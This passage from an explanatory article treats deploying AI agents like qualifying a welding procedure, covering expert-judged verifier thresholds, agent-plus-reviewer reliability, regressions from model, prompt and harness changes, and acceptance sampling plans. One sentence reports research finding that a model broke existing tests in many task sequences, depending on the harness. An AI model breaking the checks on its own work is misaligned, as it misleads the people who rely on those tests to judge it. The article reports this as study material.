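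Hegazy and colleagues propose a different rule for when to stop. It uses past runs with known correct and incorrect answers to measure how strongly the latest verifier scores indicate that a new answer is correct. The rule accepts an answer only if this evidence exceeds a threshold that accounts for the number of attempts. As long as new runs resemble the past ones, it keeps the expected share of wrong answers among the accepted ones below a chosen level, however the agent adapts during a run. They tested the rule on simulated data and on protein design, where they judged correctness using a prediction model that needs more compute.

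### Setting the verifier with expert judgements

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) keeps the usual workflow and uses expert judgements to choose its settings, which are a verifier threshold s and a retry limit m. The agent gets up to m attempts, and the workflow releases the first answer that scores at least s. If no answer does, the task goes to a human expert.

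The method works as follows:

1. The company fixes the model, the verifier, the candidate rules, the highest acceptable error rate α and the accepted risk δ.
2. It draws pilot tasks at random and gives each one a random threshold from the list. The agent works on the task until an answer reaches that threshold or the attempts run out.
3. An expert judges each answer that reaches its threshold. The pilot continues until the experts have made n judgements. Tasks without a passing answer still count when the company estimates how much work each rule would automate.
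4. For each rule, the company counts the judged answers that the rule would have released, R, and the errors among them, B. It then runs an exact binomial test.
5. It corrects for testing many rules at once and approves those that still pass.
6. It picks the approved rule that would automate the most tasks. If no rule passes, experts keep doing all the work.

The test in step 4 calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α:

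p-value = P(Binomial(R, α) ≤ B)

A small p-value is evidence that the true error rate is below the tolerance. With a 5% tolerance and one error among 100 released answers, the p-value is 0.037. With no errors, the p-value is (1 − α)^R, the same as the zero-failure formula.

We can use one judgement to evaluate several rules. If an answer first reaches the threshold on the second attempt, every rule with that threshold and a limit of at least two attempts would have released it. A rule with a different threshold might have released a different answer, so that threshold needs its own judgements.

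For step 5, Cho and Sun use a weighted version of Holm's method, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction. It tests the most promising rule first against a strict standard, loosens the standard slightly after each approval, and stops at the first failure. The weights reserve a third of the accepted risk for rules with the highest retry limit, because those automate the most work at any given threshold.

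The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it selects has an error rate of at most α among the answers that rule releases. This holds even if the verifier's scores are unreliable, because the experts' judgements determine which rules pass. But the guarantee requires that future tasks come from the same population as the pilot tasks and that the model and verifier stay the same.

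#### Why expert effort is hard to avoid

Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound on the number of expert judgements. Let Δ be the quality margin, the gap between the tolerance and the true error rate of a rule that automates enough work. Let η be the accepted chance of failing to reach the automation target. Any method that meets both requirements in every case needs at least

n ≥ C · [ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η)] / Δ²

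where C is a constant that depends on the tolerance. Halving the margin therefore makes the minimum number of judgements four times as large.

The proof uses two hypothetical agents that give identical answers and get identical verifier scores on every task. They differ only in how many of those answers meet the experts' standard, with one agent slightly better than the tolerance and the other slightly worse. More runs can't distinguish them, so only expert judgements help. Experts could memorise the tasks they have judged, but those are a tiny share of all possible tasks.

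In Cho and Sun's simulations, the method needed 600 judgements when the margin was 5 percentage points and 16,300 when it was 1 point. The increase is about 27-fold, close to the 25-fold increase expected from the inverse-square rule. A better agent therefore needs fewer judgements to qualify, even if it automates no more tasks.

### The financial case study

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, such as how fast a division's service sales grew in the year when its product sales peaked. In each of ten rounds, a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered the questions, and a stronger model scored the answers and suggested corrections. Accuracy rose from 53.60% in the first round to 78.31% in the second and 88.65% in the tenth. If every final answer had been released, more than 11% would have been wrong, over twice the 5% tolerance.

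High verifier scores did not guarantee correct answers. A rule that released an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 out of 1 automated 76.90% of the test questions, but 5.72% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores removed the errors but automated only 1.30% of questions.

With the tolerance at 5% and δ at 10%, Cho and Sun repeated their own method 30 times for each number of expert judgements and tested the selected rules on 1,000 other questions:

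| Expert judgements | Average share of questions automated | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The averages make the improvement look more gradual than it was. In nearly every successful repetition, the method chose the same rule, which allows up to ten attempts, releases an output only at a perfect score, and automates 25% of questions. With 1,000 judgements, the method approved this rule in 3 of 30 repetitions and sent everything to experts in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved the rule in 29 of 30. The agent was equally capable each time, so approvals rose because the method had more evidence.

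So many judgements were necessary partly because most of them tested other rules. Far more answers reached the two lower thresholds than got a perfect score, so probably no more than about 130 of the first 1,000 judgements tested the rule that eventually passed. With so few judgements, that rule could pass only if the experts found at most one error. A company that already suspected that only a perfect score would suffice could test that threshold alone and save much of the effort.

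The 1.20% error rate is based on about 3 wrong answers among the 250 that the rule released, so the true rate could plausibly be around 3%, which is still below the tolerance. A company should also expect noisier judgements than the ones used here. The researchers graded answers against the dataset's answer key rather than asking a panel of experts, corrected the grades with help from an AI tool and settled ambiguous cases themselves. They also dropped 377 questions that had no reliable answer.

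The same rule had an error rate of 1.48% in the calibration data on 1,676 of the hardest questions, but the method never approved it at the 5% tolerance, even with 800 judgements. At a 10% tolerance, where the gap between the error rate and the tolerance is more than twice as wide, the method approved the rule in 22 of 30 repetitions.

On the hard questions, retries also helped or hurt depending on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, 13.46% of the answers that passed in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.68% of those that first passed later. But at a threshold of 1.00, only 2 of the 238 answers that first passed in later rounds were wrong. A company therefore can't assume that fewer attempts are safer, and has to test each combination of threshold and number of attempts.

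Whether qualification saves expert time depends on volume. Running the agent and verifier for the whole study cost about $317, so the main expense would be the experts' time. If judging an answer takes as long as producing one, the time spent on 5,000 judgements is recovered only once the agent has released 5,000 answers, which means handling 20,000 tasks if it releases a quarter of them. At the billing company's 1,000 changes a month, that would take 20 months, and the qualified procedure would have to stay in use throughout.

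### Qualifying the agent together with its reviewers

Cho and Sun limit errors among the answers that nobody reviews. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead qualify the whole system, including the people who review some of the work. They call their method READY, for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies AI data and evaluations.

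One example is auditing medical records. An agent searches a patient's record and decides, for instance, whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives one of four verdicts (yes, no, not enough data or medically ambiguous) and states how confident it is. A simple review policy accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the others to a clinician.

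Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases, which they split at random into two halves of 375. For each system, they used the first half to find the threshold that needed the least human review while reaching the target plus a safety margin of 5 percentage points. They then froze the threshold and tested it on the second half. If a system fails, testing another threshold requires new cases, as does any other change to the policy.

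The margin is there because the threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually does so partly by luck. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies qualified with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

The reliability of the whole system is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where c is the share of cases that the policy accepts without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases and h is the success rate of human review. To qualify, a system needs more than an estimate above the target. The researchers replace a with its exact one-sided 95% lower confidence limit, and the resulting value of R has to reach the target.

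For Claude Sonnet 5 and a target of 76%, the policy accepted 264 of the 375 cases, and about 221 of those verdicts were correct. The acceptance rate c is therefore 0.704, and the accuracy a of the accepted verdicts is about 0.837. With h = 0.9, the estimate of R is 85.6%. Replacing a with its lower limit of about 0.795 reduces the estimate to 82.6%, so the system qualifies.

The study did not measure h, the rate at which review succeeds. The researchers assumed it was 90% because the medical dataset has no results from real clinicians reviewing the agents' verdicts. If the rate were only 80%, nine of the 16 systems could reach the 76% target only by sending every case to a clinician. The researchers also report the lowest rate at which each frozen policy still qualifies, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

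A target of 76% is also very low for medical work. About 16% of the verdicts that Sonnet 5's policy accepted without review were wrong, and the system still qualified. If clinicians are assumed to be 90% reliable, no policy could make the whole system more than 90% reliable, because no agent did better than the clinicians on the cases it kept. The case study shows how to run a qualification, but a hospital would need a much higher target and real data on its reviewers.

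Chatrath and colleagues state several other limits. They tested only policies that accept or review a finished verdict, not ones where a person steps in while the agent is working. A qualification covers only the kind of cases in the test and the exact versions of the model, tools and evaluation. The confidence level applies to each system separately, so if all 16 had been just short of the target, the expected number qualifying by luck could have been nearly one.

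The versions are part of a record similar to welding's procedure qualification record. It identifies the cases, the model, the software around it, the scoring rules and the random seeds. The target and the assumption about human review are stored separately, so a company that later measures its reviewers' performance can recalculate the result without running the agent again.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

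Two models with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review to qualify. Without review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the medical audits right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

The main reason is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect verdict, Sonnet 5's stated confidence was higher for the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well stated confidence separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

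The exact gap of 9.6 percentage points shouldn't be taken too seriously, because agents tend to state their confidence in round numbers. This often leaves a policy with only a few thresholds to choose from, so it may send more cases to review than necessary. Two other systems, Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3, had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%. But GPT-5.4 also needed more review than Sonnet 5 at other reliability levels. To reach an estimated reliability of 80% on the test cases, GPT-5.4 needed review of 29.3% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 12.0%.

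High accuracy didn't guarantee qualification either. GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy, at 75.7%, but its policy sent only 10.9% of cases to review. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but it failed because the lower limit, 72.5%, was below the target. Even perfect human reviewers would not have made the policy qualify, because they would have seen too few cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and its only policy that met the target sent every case to a clinician.

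The amount of review needed also depends on what counts as success. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent made a serious mistake in how it carried out the audit, sometimes while still reaching the correct verdict. When those runs were counted as failures, the review needed rose to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. For two Gemini Flash models, it rose from about 38% to 100%.

In welding terms, a benchmark score is closest to a welder's test. It shows how well a model does certain tasks, which helps a company decide which models to try. It doesn't cover the company's own tasks, tools, verifier or rule for calling in a person, all of which can determine how many defects reach customers.

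## Which changes end a qualification

Welding codes list the essential variables of a procedure, but there is no agreed list for AI agents. The candidates for the billing agent are the model version, the system prompt (standing instructions the model gets with every task), the tools and permissions, the documents it searches, the verifier, the retry limit, the sampling settings, the mix of tasks and the people who review its work.

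An agent can also fail a task it passed yesterday even though nothing has changed, because a model's output is partly random. To measure the effect of a change, researchers therefore need to know how much results vary when they rerun the same agent unchanged. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran coding agents on 45 hard software repairs. At the median, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching to another model changed the outcome of 26%.

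### The model and its settings

A new model version can be better on average and still fail at tasks the old one could do. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small open models on a set of short programming problems. The old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The researchers had switched off random sampling, so these failures were not due to chance. Larger models may fail fewer of the problems their predecessors solved.

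Sampling settings control how random a model's choices are, and related settings control how long it reasons before answering. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users noticed the difference, and the company reversed the change a month later.

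Liu and Han switched reasoning off for one model and ran it in three harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and controls its input. The pass rate fell by 11 percentage points in one harness and rose by 2 and 3 points in the other two. The 11-point fall amounts to five of the 45 tasks, so some of it could be chance. None of the three harnesses sends its own sampling settings, so the model provider's defaults apply. A company that relies on defaults should record their values, or it won't know when they change.

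### Prompts, tools and documents

Adding one sentence to a system prompt can lower the quality of an agent's work. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail, and the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. It removed the sentence four days after release.

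Rewording can also push results in opposite directions. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports on agents in simulated public services. In an education scenario, one model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt. That share fell to 0% under one rewording and rose to 100% under another. The percentages are rough because each version had ten runs, but a swing from 0% to 100% is hard to explain by chance.

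Changing a prompt's purpose can also have a large effect. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared a system prompt that encouraged tool use with one that stressed safety. The share of safe tool calls differed between the two prompts by 21 points for Claude and 57 points for GPT-5.2. An ordinary edit would usually have a much smaller effect, but the difference between the models suggests that a company can't assume a new model will react to its prompt as the old one did.

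Tools can change the defect rate through details that people may not consider part of the procedure, such as the wording of an error message. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested how agents respond when a tool refuses a request because it has received too many. When the error message contained only an instruction to wait before retrying, 6% of agents recovered, compared with 88% when it also named the call to repeat. The tool's owner can reword such a message at any time. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that adding or modifying tools severely impaired agents, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference.

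Permissions mostly affect how much harm a defect does. A billing agent that can only draft a wrong refund causes less trouble than one that can pay it. But new permissions also make possible new kinds of defect that the original trial could not have included.

The evidence on replacing the whole harness conflicts. *Position* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.6's success rate varies by 20 points or more between harnesses. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and found that switching harness changed 13% of outcomes on the hard tasks, the same share as a rerun did. Their result deserves more weight, because most published comparisons rely on single runs and some harnesses are better adapted to the test than others.

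Still, Liu and Han found large effects for particular combinations. One harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model, but 14 points above one of them with a second model. It probably fell behind with the first because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that one model broke existing tests in 26% of task sequences under a minimal harness and in 36% to 62% under three others. Memory also matters. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model very little room for its conversation history. Shortening old tool results as that room filled up, and stepping in when the agent stalled, raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

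Changing the documents an agent searches can create defects even if the agent behaves as before. If someone replaces the billing company's tax table with an outdated one, the agent will follow the same procedure but apply the wrong rates. The effect depends entirely on the documents, so no general figure would be useful.

### The verifier and the retry limit

The verifier has a direct effect on the defect rate, because it decides which answers the company releases. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it, and b the chance that it is wrong and the verifier accepts it. If the agent retries until the verifier accepts an answer, and the attempts are independent, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the share of released answers that are wrong:

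share wrong = b / (a + b)

Suppose 80% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 76% of attempts are correct and accepted (a = 0.76), 2% are wrong and accepted (b = 0.02), and 2.6% of released answers are wrong. If a new verifier still accepts 95% of correct answers but accepts 20% of wrong ones, b doubles and 5% of released answers are wrong, although the agent is no worse.

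Many verifiers are themselves AI models, so a model update can change them too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model that graded how relevant a passage was to a search. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human grades from 56% to 36% on one dataset. Across both datasets, 28.0% of judgements went from right to wrong. (The paper calls this a share of the old model's correct judgements, but agreement fell too much for that, so it must be a share of all judgements.) With a minor update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% went from right to wrong.

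The same GPT update slightly improved agreement under a second prompt, which told the model to grade passages against a list of questions. Whether an update helps a verifier can therefore depend on the verifier's prompt.

The formula for the share of answers that are wrong doesn't include a retry limit. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, raising the limit releases more answers but doesn't change the share that are wrong. In practice, later attempts tend to be on harder tasks, so they can have a higher share of errors, as with the loose threshold in Cho and Sun's study.

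Retries can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 answers and the model tried each question again. This corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers but made 50 of the 67 right ones wrong, for a net gain of eight. At those rates, if a dozen more of the flagged answers had been right, retrying would have reduced the number of right answers.

### The tasks and the reviewers

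A change in the mix of tasks may matter more than anything the engineers change. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 0.3% for the harness. The model's share would have been larger if the three models had differed more in ability.

Suppose the billing agent has a 1% defect rate on simple requests and 20% on complicated ones. If 10% of requests are complicated, the overall rate is 2.9%. If a new product raises that share to 30%, the rate becomes 6.7%, even though every version number in the qualification record is unchanged.

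Human reviewers belong on the list if the qualification depends on them. In the software firm that doubled its output, reviewers commented on far fewer changes once their workload doubled. If a qualification depends on reviewers catching 90% of errors, it should record their workload and what they can see, as well as their training.

### Why ranges are hard to set

Welding committees have reason to expect that a procedure tested on 20 mm plate will also work at 25 mm, because heat flows through both in much the same way and engineers know roughly what happens as thickness grows. Prompts and models have no comparable scale on which nearby values behave alike. Two prompts that differ by one sentence can give very different results, and version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed.

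Sheng and Lu tested whether measurable signals, such as the new model's confidence or the shift in the probabilities it gives to words, could predict which correct answers an update would break. Several signals helped on some tasks, but none was best across tasks and updates. Most also require access to a model's internal values, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

Experience could eventually provide rough ranges, as it did for prequalified welds. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness with the model fixed. Changes to how the harness manages the conversation history or communicates with the model most often came with worse results. Changes to security features and extensions were mostly harmless. But the study covered only one harness and 50 tasks. The project's automatic checks had missed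 every drop in quality that the paper describes in detail.

Little research addresses how long a validation lasts. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and only 14 were mainly about validity over time. For now, the cautious rule is to treat a change as essential if it affects what the model reads, how it produces an answer, or which answers the company releases. Changing the colour of a dashboard would not count as essential, but rewording an error message would, because the model reads it.

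### Changes the company did not make

Most companies rent their models from a provider, which can change a model without telling them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next words. A lasting shift in those probabilities means something has changed.

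They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per hosted model per year. None affected the 19 models hosted by OpenAI. Almost all affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but these companies were running for customers. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

The test costs only about 14 cents a year per model, but it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, as 23% of the services on one large marketplace did. It can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the defect rate has changed. An alarm is a reason to retest, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the qualification still holds.

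The usual defence is version pinning, requesting a specific dated release instead of the newest one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning where possible and rerunning the tests after any update, however small. Pinning prevents unplanned switches to announced upgrades, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that users have no practical way to check that a pinned model stays the same. Providers also eventually retire old versions.

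Pinning the model version leaves the harness free to change, and some harnesses install updates without the user's approval, so a company needs to pin both. The 2026 problems with Claude Code came from Anthropic's changes to the product, and companies that called the models directly were unaffected. One change had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour. The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

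Under ISO 15614-1, a welding procedure qualification is valid only in workshops or sites under the same technical and quality control as the manufacturer that obtained it, and that manufacturer must remain fully responsible for the welding. Applied to agents, this rule would stop a company from relying on a vendor's trial of the same agent.

The rule also exposes a weakness in the company's own trial, because the company is responsible for the billing changes but doesn't control the model that writes them. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would give it that control. Otherwise it needs a contract that requires notice of changes, and monitoring in case it isn't notified. Checking a random sample of ongoing work, the subject of the next section, can reveal a higher defect rate whatever its cause.

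### Rules for planned changes

The pharmaceutical industry has a detailed proposal for deciding when to retest an agent. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, describe a framework that researchers at AstraZeneca, IQVIA, NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine, published in November 2026. They reviewed 113 sources, compared existing regulations and standards, and interviewed 18 experts. The framework has four layers:

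1. Define the intended use and the risk.
2. Put basic controls in place, such as limited permissions, logs and change control.
3. Test the agent's behaviour, including its intermediate steps.
4. Document the evidence, with the conditions that require a new validation.

To calculate the risk score, assessors rate the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, then multiply that rating by factors for how hard its actions are to undo, how hard they are to explain, and how they could affect patients. An agent that suggests ways to speed up slow recruitment in a clinical trial scores 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or 11.7, which counts as high risk and calls for more testing and closer monitoring.

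The triggers for revalidation depend on the use. An agent that analyses disease statistics needs revalidation after a material change to its data sources, rules for selecting patients, models, prompts, analytical tools, orchestration (how the parts work together), access permissions or intended use. This is close to a list of essential variables, but it has no ranges, so someone still has to decide whether a reworded prompt is a "material" change.

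Two assessors might well decide differently, and nobody has yet tested how often they would agree. Burugupalli and colleagues chose the multipliers for illustration, and a milder set moved three of their four examples into a lower risk category. They plan a 12-to-18-month evaluation at two or more organisations. They also suggest making controlled changes to an agent without telling the assessors which ones should matter. This would test the triggers directly.

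The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can settle some of these decisions in advance. Normally, a significant change to an approved medical device needs a new review. A manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft.

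This resembles a range of qualification, except that the manufacturer must still run the agreed tests for each change. It suits AI better because nobody can be sure beforehand that a change to an AI system is harmless.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance don't count. Anyone other than the provider who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's legal duties, which is similar to ISO's rule about responsibility.

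The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set the high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for most listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products like medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so companies should check the current text. An agent that edits billing software would probably not count as high-risk.

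### Three ways to test a model upgrade

Suppose the billing company qualified its agent by judging 181 random outputs and allowing up to four defects, which shows with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 5%. The provider now offers a new model version. The company keeps the prompt, tools, verifier and retry limit the same, and an engineer needs two hours to judge each output. It has three options:

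| Method | Expert time | What a good result shows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retest: 181 new tasks, at most 4 defects | 362 hours | Defect rate below 5% | Whether the new version is better than the old one |
| Reduced retest: 30 new tasks, no defects | 60 hours | Defect rate below about 9.5% | Whether the agent still meets the 5% limit |
| Side by side: both versions on 181 new tasks | 724 hours | Same as a full retest, plus which tasks only one version gets wrong | Small differences between the versions |

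The reduced retest is good at catching a large rise in the defect rate but can miss a smaller one. If the upgrade raised the rate to 20%, the chance of seeing no defects in 30 outputs would be about 0.1%. At a rate of 5%, it would be 21%. A welding committee could justify a smaller test by arguing that the old results are still evidence about the new conditions, but a company changing models would be guessing that they are.

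In a side-by-side comparison, only the tasks where the two versions' results differ help show which is better. Suppose the new version gets four tasks wrong that the old version gets right, and both get the rest right. The new version passes the retest with four defects. It looks worse than the old one, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 12.5% of the time. The company therefore knows that the new version meets the limit, but not whether it is worse than the old one.

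The comparison also gives engineers four failures to examine. If all four involve refunds, the company can keep refunds on the old version or send them to a person, although either change to the workflow needs its own test. The company has to run the comparison before the provider retires the old version. It can halve the time by reusing tasks and verdicts from the original trial, if those tasks still resemble current work and nobody has used them to tune the agent.

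As in the original trial, the company has to set the pass rule in advance. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) calculates how often a noisy test would approve a change that makes an agent slightly worse. In one case, the chance was 9.8% with one attempt and 18.6% if a failed change got a second attempt.

The full retest is practical once a year but not for every release. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash between May and September 2026, according to Yu and colleagues, and retesting each one would have taken the billing company 1,448 hours. The company could skip most versions and properly test the one it intends to keep.

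## Accepting batches of agent output on a sample

A company that can't run a full retest after every change can still check its agent's work as it arrives, by acceptance sampling. As before, the billing company's engineers inspect a random 50 of each weekly lot of 250 changes. The acceptance number is the largest number of defects the sample can contain for the lot to pass. Here it is zero, so a single defect holds back the lot.

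According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military first used the method to test bullets in the Second World War. A fired bullet can't be shipped, so the military couldn't test them all, but testing none would have risked failures in battle. People also sample when full inspection is too slow or too expensive, which is the usual reason for sampling agent work. The standards organisation ASTM points out that a buyer who relies on a sample must be willing to accept lots that contain some defects.

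### What the plan lets through

If defects are independent, the chance that all 50 changes are sound is (1 − p)^50, as with a run of clean qualification trials. The last two columns below assume that engineers inspect all 250 changes whenever a lot fails, and that they find and fix every defect in the changes they inspect.

| True defect rate | Chance that the lot passes | Average number inspected | Escape rate |
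|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 60 | 0.08% |
| 0.5% | 77.8% | 94 | 0.31% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 129 | 0.48% |
| 2% | 36.4% | 177 | 0.58% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 235 | 0.31% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 249 | 0.04% |

A sampling plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance that a batch passes against its true defect rate. Ideally, the curve would stay at 100% up to the worst acceptable defect rate and then drop straight to zero. Only perfect inspection of every item achieves this, according to Puntel's 1995 thesis on a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*. Larger samples bring the curve closer to the ideal.

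The acceptance quality limit (AQL) is the worst long-run average defect rate that the customer will accept from a process. The producer's risk is the chance that a lot with that defect rate fails. The consumer's risk is the chance that a clearly unacceptable lot passes. If the billing company sets the AQL at 1% and regards 5% as unacceptable, its producer's risk is 39.5% and its consumer's risk is 7.7%.

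The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk as common targets. To meet both, the engineers would have to inspect 132 changes and allow up to three defects. A process with a 1% defect rate would then pass 95.6% of the time, and one with a 5% defect rate would pass 9.9% of the time. The 50-change plan protects customers slightly better with far fewer inspections, but it fails two in five good lots.

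An acceptance number of zero may also be less strict than it sounds. The aerospace industry adopted such plans in a 2018 standard presented as putting more weight on the consumer's risk. But Chirico (2018) argues in *The Paradox of Acceptance Sampling* that most of the new plans protect the consumer less well than the older military tables, which often allow a few defects in a larger sample.

The formula gives the chance of passing for lots from a process with defect rate p, but a particular lot's chance depends on how many defects it contains. A 250-item lot with exactly five defects passes 32.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for lots from a process with a 2% defect rate. The difference grows as the sample becomes a larger share of the lot. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends the exact calculation once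 the sample exceeds a tenth of the lot, because the simpler formula can require more inspection than necessary.

If the defect rate p is constant, the average escape rate can't exceed 0.58%, which it reaches when p is about 2%. Worse lots nearly always fail, and engineers then check every change in them. At a defect rate of 5%, the engineers read 235 of the 250 changes, so sampling saves them little work compared with full inspection.

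### Tightening and relaxing inspection

Companies rarely judge each lot in isolation. The standard American tables, ASQ's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2003), are for a continuing stream of lots, and they come with rules for changing the amount of inspection as the record improves or worsens. Brown and Rutemiller, in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling*, set out the rules in an earlier military version:

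- Inspection starts at the normal level. If two of any five consecutive lots fail, it becomes tightened, usually with the same sample size but a lower acceptance number.
- Five consecutive passes bring it back to normal.
- If ten consecutive lots stay on tightened inspection, sampling stops.
- After ten consecutive passes with few enough defects in total, and with production running at a steady rate, the customer may switch to a much smaller sample. One poor result ends this reduced inspection.

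A later version stops sampling after five lots on tightened inspection, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*.

The billing company can't lower an acceptance number of zero, so it would have to tighten inspection by checking more changes, say 80. With a defect rate of 1%, the chance that at least two of five lots fail is 65%, so tightened inspection would start soon. Each lot would then pass 45% of the time, and five in a row would pass only 2% of the time. The agent would almost certainly stay on tightened inspection until sampling stopped, which is sensible if 1% is too high but means the company has chosen the wrong plan if it is happy with 1%.

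Brown and Rutemiller calculated how often lots pass in the long run when switching rules tighten or relax inspection. With an AQL of 0.4% and the smallest samples they compared, 83% of lots passed when the defect rate equaled the AQL, and 40% passed when it was three times the AQL. With the largest samples, the figures were 98% and 13%. Switching rules therefore help, but they don't make up for a small sample. Critics, especially Japanese manufacturers, considered the rules too harsh on suppliers whose quality was near the AQL.

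For agents, reduced inspection should end whenever the company changes the model or another essential variable, because the good record came from the old version. With weekly lots, qualifying for reduced inspection takes ten weeks, and a provider may release a new model before then.

### How the piping code samples welds

Weld inspection also escalates when a sample fails. For ordinary process piping, the ASME B31.3 code requires X-rays of a random 5% of the butt welds in each lot. When a weld fails, the inspector examines two more by the same welder. For each of those that fails, the inspector examines another two. If any of these fail, the code requires examining or replacing everything the sample represents. Feder (2011) quotes an official interpretation from 1982 that uses a lot of 20 welds, where 5% is one weld.

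Suppose one welder made all 20, and each weld has a 10% chance of being defective. Assume that the draws are independent and the X-rays show every defect. The lot gets a full examination only if three successive rounds find a defect:

1. The first weld fails with probability 0.1.
2. Of the next two, exactly one fails with probability 0.18, and both fail with probability 0.01.
3. After one failure, the inspector takes two more welds, and at least one fails with probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. After two failures, the inspector takes four more, and at least one fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.344.

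The chance of a full examination is therefore

0.1 × (0.18 × 0.19 + 0.01 × 0.344) ≈ 0.0038

The lot avoids full examination about 99.6% of the time. If exactly two of the 20 welds are defective, the lot always avoids it, because full examination requires at least three defective welds. Even a welder who gets half of all welds wrong would avoid it about 70% of the time.

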